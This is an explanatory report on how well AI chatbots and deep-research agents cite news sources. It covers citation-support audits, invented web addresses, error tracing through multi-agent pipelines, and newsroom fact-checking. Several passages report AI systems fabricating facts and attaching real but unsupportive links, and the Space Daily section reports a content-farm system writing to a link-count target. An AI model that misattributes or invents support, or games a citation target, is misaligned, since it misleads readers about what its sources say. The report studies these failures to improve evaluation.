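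The right-hand column probably makes some chatbots look worse than they would in conversation. The most helpful reply to the question about Project 2025 would be "53%, but the figure comes from the Center for Progressive Reform", which the multiple-choice format doesn't allow. Claude often noticed the problem in its reasoning but still picked a wrong option. In open text, it might have warned the reader. This defence does not apply to GPT-5, which missed most of the false premises.

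The chatbots in NPR's test in August did much better with false premises. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the tests also used different kinds of false premises. Propaganda about a bombed monastery spreads widely, so a chatbot that searches for it is likely to find articles debunking it. Nobody has written an article denying that the Heritage Foundation produced the 53% figure, so to catch that error the chatbot has to find the original story and identify who supplied the number. Ordinary slips of memory are more like the Heritage Foundation error, which is a good reason to include such questions when evaluating a news agent.

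### How 45% flawed and 88% accurate can both be true

The two best-known results seem to contradict each other, since one suggests that almost half of answers are bad and the other that nearly nine in ten are right. But the audits asked different questions and had different definitions of failure:

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Who judged | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, mid-2025 | 30 general news questions | A significant problem of any kind | Journalists | 45% |
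| EBU, mid-2025 | The same | A significant inaccuracy or misquotation | Journalists | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,100 details from that day's BBC articles | The wrong option out of five | Software, against an answer key | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | One day's details | A wrong answer in the chatbot's own words | Three judge models | 29–30% |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | Researchers | 14% |

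The fairest comparison uses the rows where the chatbots wrote their own answers and the judges assessed only accuracy. The EBU's failure rate then falls from 45% to 20%, while that of Suzgun and colleagues rises from 12% to about 30%, which reverses which study looks more favourable to the chatbots.

This does not mean that chatbots got worse between 2025 and 2026. The later questions were harder because each asked for a precise detail from a story that had just appeared, while many of the EBU's questions were about well-known matters, such as where Elon Musk comes from. The EBU's 20% leaves out inaccuracies that the journalists rated as minor, whereas an answer about a single detail is either right or wrong. The two studies also tested different models, about nine months apart.

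Longer answers also have more chances to fail because they make more claims, as with the Washington Post's podcast scripts. Auditing whole answers could therefore produce a very different failure rate from auditing single facts, even for the same assistant.

The most relevant figure for source faithfulness is the EBU's 31% for sourcing, or about 21% without Gemini's unlinked answers. The 88% is almost irrelevant to it, because a chatbot could get that score without citing a single page. Even the 21% is a share of answers rather than claims, so it does not show how many links in a typical answer fail. Tests of citations in long research reports come closer to measuring that, because they check each link individually.

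## What do format, link and freshness checks miss?

The source supports only one of the five claims in the invented digest of the council meeting. Suppose the agent wrote it on 5 March from a local newspaper's report of 4 March, and that an evaluator applies a typical set of surface metrics:

| Check | Rule | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Each item has a headline, a date and at least one citation. | A headline, a date and four citations | Pass |
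| Link | The cited address returns a readable page. | The newspaper's report opens. | Pass |
| Freshness | The source is no more than seven days old. | The report is one day old. | Pass |

A stricter format rule that requires a citation after every sentence would flag the uncited claim that the rise starts in June. The agent could satisfy that rule by pasting the same link a fifth time. Citation precision would then fall from 1/4 to 1/5 and recall would stay at 1/5, so the digest would pass the format check with slightly worse citations.

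Each check still catches some errors. A format check would have caught the missing mascots in the Columbus Dispatch, and it flags answers that lack a link, as 42% of Gemini's did in the EBU's study. A link check finds addresses that a model invented. A freshness check would have flagged the 2006 article that Copilot cited for a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford". All three take so little compute that they can run on every summary, and nobody needs to read a summary that fails them.

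However, format scores no longer separate good models from bad ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations and counted the claims that had a citation nearby. By the narrowest definition of "nearby", GPT-4.1 mini scored 47.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8%, Claude Opus 5 97.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 100%. A correctly formatted citation also doesn't mean that the model used the page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

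### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported claims

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC measured the gap between surface quality and support. They tested 14 models on 130 research queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with in-text citations.

A program then split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its links. It recognises several citation formats, including numbered references and links in the text. Because it uses no language model, the same report always yields the same pairs. A citation at the end of a passage applies to all the uncited sentences before it. If the council digest had been one paragraph with a single link at the end, the program would have produced five pairs.

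Each pair then received a score of 0 or 1 for its link, its relevance and its support, with judge models giving the last two. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim | Relevant but unsupported, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 31.1% |
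| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

The last column is the relevance score minus the support score, which gives the minimum share of citations that lead to a page on the right topic but don't support the claim. For GPT-5.4, that minimum is nearly half.

All 11 commercial models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance, but between 39% and 77% on support. The three open models did worse at producing validly cited reports, succeeding on only 17% to 40% of queries.

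The surface scores are also a poor guide to which model is better. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini had the best links of the 11 commercial models but two of the three lowest support scores. The rank correlation between working links and support is about zero, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Between relevance and support it is about 0.55. A publisher would have done about as well choosing a model at random as choosing by links, but choosing by relevance would have helped somewhat.

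### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a search or opens a page. They ran two models at seven limits:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
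| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so someone watching only those scores would have seen no change. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and an ordinary news question could easily fall within that range.

The study reports an average drop of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1. In relative terms, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

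The starting rates are uncertain because the study does not report how many citations each percentage is based on. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. With 11 out of 14, GPT-5.4's true starting rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%, but its later fall to 16.7% would still be too large to attribute to chance. With 4 out of 5, Claude's decline could be due to chance, although the scores fell at almost every step.

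Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model mixes up facts when it has more pages to combine. Another possible cause is that the model receives less of each page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small model, found that support depended on how much of each source the writing model received, whether or not the agent had picked the right source. A long search may leave room for only a few lines from each page, especially if other agents condense the pages first.

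Deeper searching may still produce a better report overall. *LifeSearch* (2026) compared 12 newer systems on everyday research tasks, and those that took more steps tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. These were different models, so the extra steps may not have caused the higher scores. LifeSearch also rewards complete coverage, which a per-citation score ignores. An agent could find twice as many useful facts in a long search and still cite the wrong pages for a larger share of them.

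### How far to trust the support scores

The support score counts uncertain cases as failures. Some of those claims may be fine, and the published scores do not show how common uncertain cases are. Other researchers label them separately. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient". Wu and colleagues add a label for partial support and tell their judge not to count a failure to obtain a page as a contradiction. Labels like these could help an editor distinguish a digest with many false claims from one that cites pages the checker couldn't read.

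The amount of text the judge received matters more. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, which covers most news stories but only the start of a government report. Onweller and colleagues don't state a limit for the support judge. If the same limit applied, the judge would have failed every claim whose evidence came further down, and scores would have dropped most for models that cite long documents. Part of the decline with search depth could then have come from agents reaching longer documents.

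The scoring also penalises sentences that draw on several sources, because it checks each citation separately. The earlier sentence about cycling, which cites one page for each benefit, would fail twice. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) raises this objection to a similar score in DeepResearch Bench. Longer searches probably produce more such sentences, which could be another reason for the decline. The rule that one citation covers all the uncited sentences before it has a similar effect, since the writer may have meant the link only for the last sentence.

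People reviewed between 50 and 100 of the support judge's decisions to calibrate it, but Onweller and colleagues do not name the judge model or report how often the reviewers agreed with it. If the judge wrongly rejected one in five supported citations and made no other mistakes, the true support rate would be about 60% instead of 48% for GPT-5.4, 49% instead of 39% for GPT-5 Mini, and 96% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of the best model's citations may therefore have been supported.

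The number of queries is also somewhat uncertain. The success rates of the 14 models, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of one thirtieth. 130 queries could not produce these rates, so each model probably answered 30. Pixtral Large, an open model, had a perfect link score but a 17% success rate, so its link score may be based on only five reports.

The large gap between relevance and support holds despite these doubts, at least for the weaker models. For GPT-5.4 to have no gap, the judge would have to have wrongly rejected at least 46 of every 100 citations. Reviewers who checked even 50 decisions against the full pages would have noticed an error rate that high. The exact percentages, the order of models a few points apart, and the size of the drop with search depth are much less certain.

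None of these scores covers the newest models, but the pattern has not disappeared. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) asked six newer systems whether anyone had already studied various research questions. The researchers also supplied the papers directly, to rule out poor search as the cause. The systems claimed 38 times that a supplied paper came close to answering the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The sample is small, and the true share of rejected claims could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. In these cases too, the cited paper was real and on a related subject, but the model overstated what it covered.

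### Addresses that never existed

A dead link may point to a page that has moved or to one that the model invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tell the two apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages:

1. Request the address. An error or a failed connection means that the page does not open. The researchers set aside refusals with the error code 403, because they usually mean that a site is blocking software.
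2. For each page that does not open, look for an archived copy from any date.
3. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, the researchers count the address as invented.

This test was applied in April 2026 to reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses in the reports did not open, and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed.

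| System | Did not open | Apparently never existed | Had once existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Stale links and invented links need different fixes. Stale links suggest that the system did search, but used an outdated index. GPT-4.1 had no stale links, which suggests that the model generated its bad addresses instead of finding them through a search. Requiring agents to cite only pages they have opened would prevent invented links, but not links to pages that later disappear.

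Rao and colleagues also report that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the simpler systems' average. The difference may come more from a fault in Gemini's agent than from long research.

The archive test counts a real page as invented if nobody archived it before it vanished, which could easily happen to a small council's minutes or a local news story that was online for a day. It also counts an invented address as stale if the archive holds an error page saved under that address. Rao and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out blocked pages. When they opened 383 of these in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. This supports leaving them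 out, but it doesn't test whether the unarchived pages were invented.

Blocked pages are a particular problem when checking news citations. In a second test, in which three models answered experts' questions, sites (mostly academic publishers) refused between 6.6% and 17.0% of requests. Many news publishers also block automated requests, so a link check that scores a blocked page as a failure, like that of Onweller and colleagues, will mark down a citation to a good article behind a paywall.

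Most dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. An agent that invents a fact and an address for it can replace the address with that of a real page on the same subject. The link check would then pass, and the reader would lose the most obvious sign that something was wrong.

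### New pages with old facts

A freshness check reads the date of a page, but a page can be newer than the facts in it. Quakebot's 2017 alert was about an earthquake from 1925. More ordinary cases are harder to notice. Suppose the council adopts the rise in water charges on 20 April, and a week later a newspaper reuses an old paragraph saying that the council is still studying it. An agent that prefers the newest source will report that the rise is still being studied.

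The right source may also be old. The best source for the decision that overturned Roe v. Wade is the 2022 ruling. A rule that sources must be less than a month old would exclude it and push the agent towards a recent article that only mentions the ruling in passing. The age limit should therefore depend on the claim. "The council meets tonight" needs a recent page, but minutes of any age can support "the council voted 5–4 on 3 March".

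Agents do not reliably favour newer pages on their own. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared the pages that two versions of ChatGPT cited with those they found but did not cite. When a cited page was paired with an uncited one, the cited page was newer about 48% of the time for one version and 54% for the other, close to the 50% expected by chance. A freshness check is therefore useful when recency matters.

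A model can find new material and still report it incorrectly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had three models produce reference entries for scientific papers. For recent papers, the models searched in more than 97% of cases, but only 65% of the details were right, compared with 84% across all entries where they searched. When a search goes badly, a model can fall back on its memory of an older, well-known paper, but it can't do that with today's news.

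Finally, a page can change after the agent has read it. The New York Times published an invented quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, which was online from 14 April to 1 May. A digest that repeated it on 15 April would have been faithful to a false source. By 2 May the newspaper had replaced the quotation, but the digest's link would still have worked, and an evaluator who opened it that day would have blamed the agent for inventing the words. Without a saved copy of the page as the agent read it, nobody can tell whether the agent invented the quotation or copied it.

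### Writing to the target

In April 2026 the website Space Daily published an article that began with an AI system's note to itself. According to Tobitt, the system wrote that it had all the sources it needed and would now produce the article with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks to real, verified URLs". Futurism found the note while investigating the site's owner, Brown Brothers Media.

The system apparently had one target for the number of links and another for whether they were real. The council digest had four links to a real page, so it would have met both. A target for the number of links can also make sourcing worse. A story with two facts that need a source would need two or three more links just to meet the target, and a story with 12 such facts might leave most of them unsourced.

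We can't infer the system's full instructions from one stray sentence, and "verified" may have meant more than that the links opened. In Futurism's *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, Tangermann (2026) also calls the site's articles misleading and badly sourced. The owner told Futurism that human editors now review and approve articles before publication; anyone who read this article's first line would have caught the mistake.

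Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the company bought established news sites and published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, reports that the company's articles often appeared at the very top of Google News. It also reported on 30 September that the company had stopped publishing for the time being.

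Readers also favour answers that cite sources, even irrelevant ones. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between pairs of AI answers with citations. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to win (estimated effect 0.29), and irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Even people who know the subject can be misled. In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blogger admits to believing a false AI-generated story about a company that replaced local newspapers' staff with AI, partly because the story seemed well cited.

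*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers with fewer citations from a wider range of sources. They also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list at the end, a fault readers can see without opening the sources.

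## Where in a chain of agents do unsupported claims arise?

Any agent that worked on a report could have introduced an unsupported claim, so a low support score for the finished report does not show what needs fixing. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced such claims back through the three open-source systems that had ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May: NVIDIA's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit.

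### What each agent passes on

Besides the searcher, researcher and orchestrator that all three systems share, AI-Q has a planner and MS-Agent has a reporter.

| Agent | What it works from | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The question and some early search results | An outline and a list of searches |
| Searcher | Web pages | Word-for-word snippets and short summaries |
| Researcher | Snippets and summaries | Notes with citations |
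| Reporter | Notes | A draft, one chapter at a time |
| Orchestrator | Notes, or the reporter's draft | The final report |

According to *Deep Researcher Agent*, a page in NVIDIA's AI-Q documentation, the planner prepares four to six searches. The orchestrator then runs two rounds of research by default, updating its draft and looking for gaps after each.

No agent receives everything the others have read. AI-Q's researcher, for example, gets the plan but not the planner's reasoning. NVIDIA says this is because shorter inputs cost less and models tend to forget instructions in the middle of long ones. But a qualification or citation can be lost at every hand-off.

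The agents may also run on different models. In the versions Hirsch and colleagues tested, AI-Q used GPT-5.2 for its planner and orchestrator but a much smaller model for its researcher. Tavily, a commercial search service, supplied its snippets and summaries. MS-Agent used GPT-5 for the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for the reporter and researcher, and GPT-5 nano for the searcher. TrajectoryKit ran everything on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b.

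### Testing an agent against its own inputs

Comparing each sentence with every page that a system has read would be impractical. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare it with the text that the agent received. They assume for the moment that this text is correct, and ask only whether the agent used it properly. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, works through five steps:

1. Find all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If together they do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
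2. Identify the citations that belong to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
4. Identify the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

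Suppose an orchestrator writes, "The council voted 5–4 to study a 12% rise in water charges, and the mayor abstained", and cites a newspaper report. It has one note on the vote, which cites the same report, and another on the mayor's abstention, which cites the council's minutes.

The judge finds both notes in step 1, and together they support the whole sentence. Both have citations, so the sentence also passes step 3. It has a citation of its own, so it passes step 4. But step 5 removes the note about the mayor, because the sentence doesn't cite the minutes. The remaining note covers only the vote, so the verdict is insufficient citations. Small changes to the example produce the other verdicts:

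| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The sentence says that the mayor voted against. | Hallucination |
| The note about the mayor has no citation. | Reliance on uncited input |
| The sentence has no citation. | Uncited output |
| The sentence cites the report and the minutes. | Correct |

The last step can be too strict. If a note cites two pages that each prove the same fact and the orchestrator keeps only one, the judge will report insufficient citations even though the remaining page is enough.

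To trace an error in a final report, the researchers start with sentences that the cited pages do not support. They test the orchestrator first. If it used its inputs properly, they test the agent that supplied the supporting passages, and continue back through the chain until they find an error or reach a web page.

One unsupported claim originated with AI-Q's searcher. Its summary of several pages included a statement that a new US Space Force office would share data on objects between the Earth and the Moon through joint databases. None of the pages contained this commitment. The researcher repeated it and attached the pages' URLs, and the orchestrator included it in the report with links to real articles.

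AI-Q has a built-in citation verification step, but NVIDIA describes it as comparing the URLs in the report with those the agents retrieved. The Space Force articles would pass because the search had found them.

### Summarising one page and combining several

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and tested up to ten sentences per agent for each task. These are the shares with a mistake:

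| Agent's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | No planner | No planner |
| Reporter's draft | No reporter | 61.6% | No reporter |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers' summaries differ so much partly because the searchers have different tasks. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, while AI-Q's search service writes one summary of all the pages it returns for a query, usually three. A summary of one page cannot combine facts from different pages or credit a fact to the wrong page.

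This comparison is between different products, so the software may explain some of the gap. MS-Agent offers better evidence because its agents use models from one family. Its searcher, which ran on the weakest model, made one mistake in 110 sentences, while its reporter, which ran on a stronger model, made mistakes in more than half of its sentences when combining notes.

Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher. About 56% of all the researcher's tested sentences therefore made a claim that its inputs did not fully support, compared with about 10% of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this is because the orchestrator uses a stronger model. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation, since it uses a small model throughout and hallucinates at every stage, but nobody has rerun the same system with the models swapped.

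Commercial agents also introduce unsupported claims as they work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the visible steps of five commercial agents and one open-source agent on 100 questions chosen as likely to cause hallucinations. It distinguishes fabrication, where nothing the agent retrieved supports a claim, from misattribution, where the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. Together, these errors affected about 22% of claims from the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity agents, 23% from Qwen's, 28% from Grok's and 32% from Salesforce's open-source agent. Misattribution accounted for between a third and two thirds of the errors. An editor could fix a misattributed claim by changing the link, but would have to remove a fabricated one.

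Zhan and colleagues also looked for errors that led to later ones. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of these earlier errors came in the first third of the research. Some concentration at the start is expected, though, because early errors have more later steps to affect.

### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

When Hirsch and colleagues traced only the errors that reached the final reports, the picture changed:

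| System | Citation recall | Errors that began at the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, 200 errors began at the orchestrator, 35 at the researcher and apparently one at the searcher. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a note about Warren Buffett's plans for his company's main holdings but left out the note's citation to his 1992 letter to shareholders.

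MS-Agent's recall is low partly because its reports sometimes cite a reporter's note by its internal code, which is useless to a reader, instead of citing a web page. A format check would catch this simpler fault, but not TrajectoryKit's most common failure, in which the orchestrator invents a precise statistic and attaches a real source to it.

AI-Q's researcher gets 70.8% of its sentences wrong, but the trace attributes only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports to it, partly because the orchestrator does not use everything in the researcher's notes. The trace also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Correcting the orchestrator would leave the invented fact in the report, and the trace would then attribute the error to the researcher.

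The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the last agent did something wrong, but some of those sentences would have been unsupported even if that agent had made no mistake. The figure also describes an older design. In a later edition of NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, a separate agent does the final writing. It reads the plan, the notes and a record of the sources, but does no research.

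The last stage is also risky because it often includes revision. AI-Q and MS-Agent both have the orchestrator edit the report repeatedly. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested what happens when deep research agents revise a finished report. On one set of questions, asking OpenAI's agent to improve only the format cut the share of its cited claims that were supported from 64% to 44%. When Perplexity's agent received only a general instruction to reflect and revise, its share fell from 72% to 16%. More detailed instructions and a dedicated revising agent did not solve the problem. An agent that makes small changes to a news digest could therefore leave claims unsupported even though they had already passed a check, so the check has to come after the last edit.

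### Do people agree with the verdicts?

To validate the method, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students classify 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence separately, and a third settled disagreements. The judge model's classifications matched the students' for 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. It was 0.71 between the two students, so the model did somewhat worse than a second person.

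With 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%. The students' instructions also describe sentences from finished reports, so the validation covers AI-Q's orchestrator but not its researcher, its searcher or the other two systems. No human check directly supports the 70.8% figure for the researcher.

Errors in the judge's verdicts matter more as a trace gets longer. To trace an unsupported claim to the researcher, the judge must first rule out the orchestrator and then identify the researcher's mistake. If each verdict is right 76% of the time and errors are independent, both will be right only about 58% of the time. The contrast between snippets and notes is large enough that it would remain despite many such errors, but the exact shares attributed to two neighbouring agents might be wrong.

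### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on their findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two remedies separately on 50 tasks. One added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other removed the researcher's notes and left the orchestrator with the raw snippets from the pages the notes cited.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
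|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Both raised recall by about five percentage points without lowering the judge model's quality score. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gains could be partly luck. Because all versions answered the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer result, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one.

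The instruction also changed which errors the orchestrator made. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the errors in the breakdown, but citation faults as a whole only fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors, so sentences with incomplete citations or uncited inputs must have become a larger share. An incomplete citation is harder to notice than a missing one because a reader has to open the cited page to find the fault.

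The researcher's share of the remaining errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Some rise is inevitable when another agent's errors fall, but if total errors fell in line with the improvement in recall, the number of researcher errors would have increased by about a third, as we would expect if the orchestrator's faults had been hiding some of them.

There is a stronger case for replacing the notes with snippets, because this removes the least reliable text in the system. It is like having a reporter go back to the original words instead of relying on a chatbot's notes.

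### Showing the model more of each source

Snippets are faithful to the page, but they may be too short. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, from July 2026, tested this with a model of 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. For each of 63 research papers, the model had to write a short, cited answer to the question the paper addressed. The experiment varied how many characters the model received from the start of each source. In one version the sources came from the model's own search, and in the other they were the works cited in the research paper.

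| Characters shown per source | Cited claims supported, sources from search | Cited claims supported, authors' sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters, or about 65 words. At 1,500 characters, the model's claims were equally well supported with or without the right sources. Scores from a second judge model also showed the gains, but with a four-point gap between the two versions at that length.

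Even at 1,500 characters, 42% of the cited claims lacked support. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its position, because the longer extracts reached beyond the title and abstract. News stories usually put the main facts first, so 400 characters might cover more of what a digest needs, but a denial, a caveat or the name of the person who supplied a figure may still come in the tenth paragraph.

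Models do not always open the page even when they can. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed after the models were trained. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its series, wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal and cited the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The model had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them.

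Luna answered from search results alone in 53.6% of cases when using its normal web search. In a controlled test of seven model configurations, the cited page contradicted 6.4% of answers when the model had opened no page, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could partly explain the difference, so Walters and colleagues also gave three models the relevant page directly. All three then accepted fewer outdated claims about which club a footballer played for. One went from accepting 14 out of 50 to none, and another from 11 out of 47 to one out of 50. The third, the smallest judging by its name, still accepted eight out of 49, down from 16, even though the page showed the new answer.

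### What it costs to keep the original text

More source text does not seem to reduce coverage. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, the model cited about 40% of the works it should have, however much of each source it saw, because its search found only 43% of them. When it saw more of each source, its answers grew by about 16%, or roughly 235 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

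Removing unsupported claims afterwards had a larger downside. In a separate test with shorter answers, a filter that dropped these claims raised the share of claims that were supported from 44% to 69%, but the answers cited only 27% of the right works, down from 39%. A news agent with such a filter might publish a more faithful digest that leaves out an important story.

A small amount of extra reading is cheap. Going from 400 to 1,500 characters for each of 20 sources adds about 5,500 tokens, or around one cent at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens. Passing on 20 complete articles of 6,000 characters each would take about 30,000 tokens, or six cents. If the orchestrator called its model 50 times with all that text and paid full price each time, the digest would cost $3. That is small for a digest that thousands of people read but large for one that a single reader has requested.

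Besides costing more money, irrelevant text around the useful passage can worsen performance. The on-device study cites Deng and colleagues' WebCiteS (2024), in which full pages led to worse citations than selected excerpts. Longer searches add more text, and they also made claims less well supported in the agents that Onweller and colleagues tested.

Several designs try to keep the original text available without sending all of it to every agent. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes passing on a compact summary while keeping the evidence available in case the agent has to revise a conclusion. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a word-for-word quotation and the page's address beside each summary of a finding. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), each piece of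 evidence comes with a citation marker that the writing model must copy unchanged. This should prevent dropped citations, though a model could still write a sentence that goes beyond the evidence.

Another option is to check a summary before handing it on. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs by general-purpose agents and found that in 29 of them the action that caused the failure followed an entry in a summary. Its remedy is to compare each entry with the original record and delete any that the record does not support. In the Space Force case, such a check could have stopped the invented commitment before it acquired any citations.

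The simplest arrangement may be practical for most news digests. Five articles of 6,000 characters each come to about 7,500 tokens, so the agent that writes the digest can read them in full instead of working from notes.

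## How do newsrooms verify claims, and how well does it work?

No agent in AI-Q's chain has to reopen the web page before passing a claim on. Newsrooms also risk passing on unchecked claims, because a story may go through a reporter and several editors. Their strictest safeguard is to have someone other than the writer compare every fact with its original source. Magazines are best known for doing this, while most daily news gets a lighter edit. When researchers asked people named in American newspaper stories to look for mistakes, those people found factual errors in about half of the stories.

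### A fact-check, line by line

A full check starts with an annotated copy of the story, in which the writer notes where each fact came from. Suppose a magazine's draft reads:

> Traffic on the Harbour Bridge has fallen by a third since the repairs, from 24,000 vehicles a day to 18,000, says Ana Ruiz, the engineer who designed them. The closure ruined five nearby shops.

The checker goes through it piece by piece:

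| Words in the draft | Writer's note | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from 24,000 vehicles a day to 18,000" | City traffic survey, page 4 | Opens the survey | Right |
| "by a third" | Own calculation | Divides the fall of 6,000 by 24,000 | Wrong. It fell by a quarter. |
| "the engineer who designed them" | Interview with Ruiz | Calls Ruiz | Wrong. She supervised the repairs, but a colleague designed them. |
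| "ruined five nearby shops" | One shopkeeper | Looks for a second source in the business register | Wrong. Two of the five had shut before the bridge did. |

The draft reads smoothly despite its three errors. The main argument for an independent checker is that the writer would probably miss these errors on rereading, because someone who already believes that Ruiz designed the repairs has no reason to call her again.

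The New Yorker and the German magazine Der Spiegel both have fact-checking departments, but even a large department depends on what the writer supplies. In December 2018 Der Spiegel revealed that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people and scenes in articles that its checkers had let through. A checker can look up a town's population, but if only the reporter met a person, the only source may be the reporter's notes, which could also be invented.

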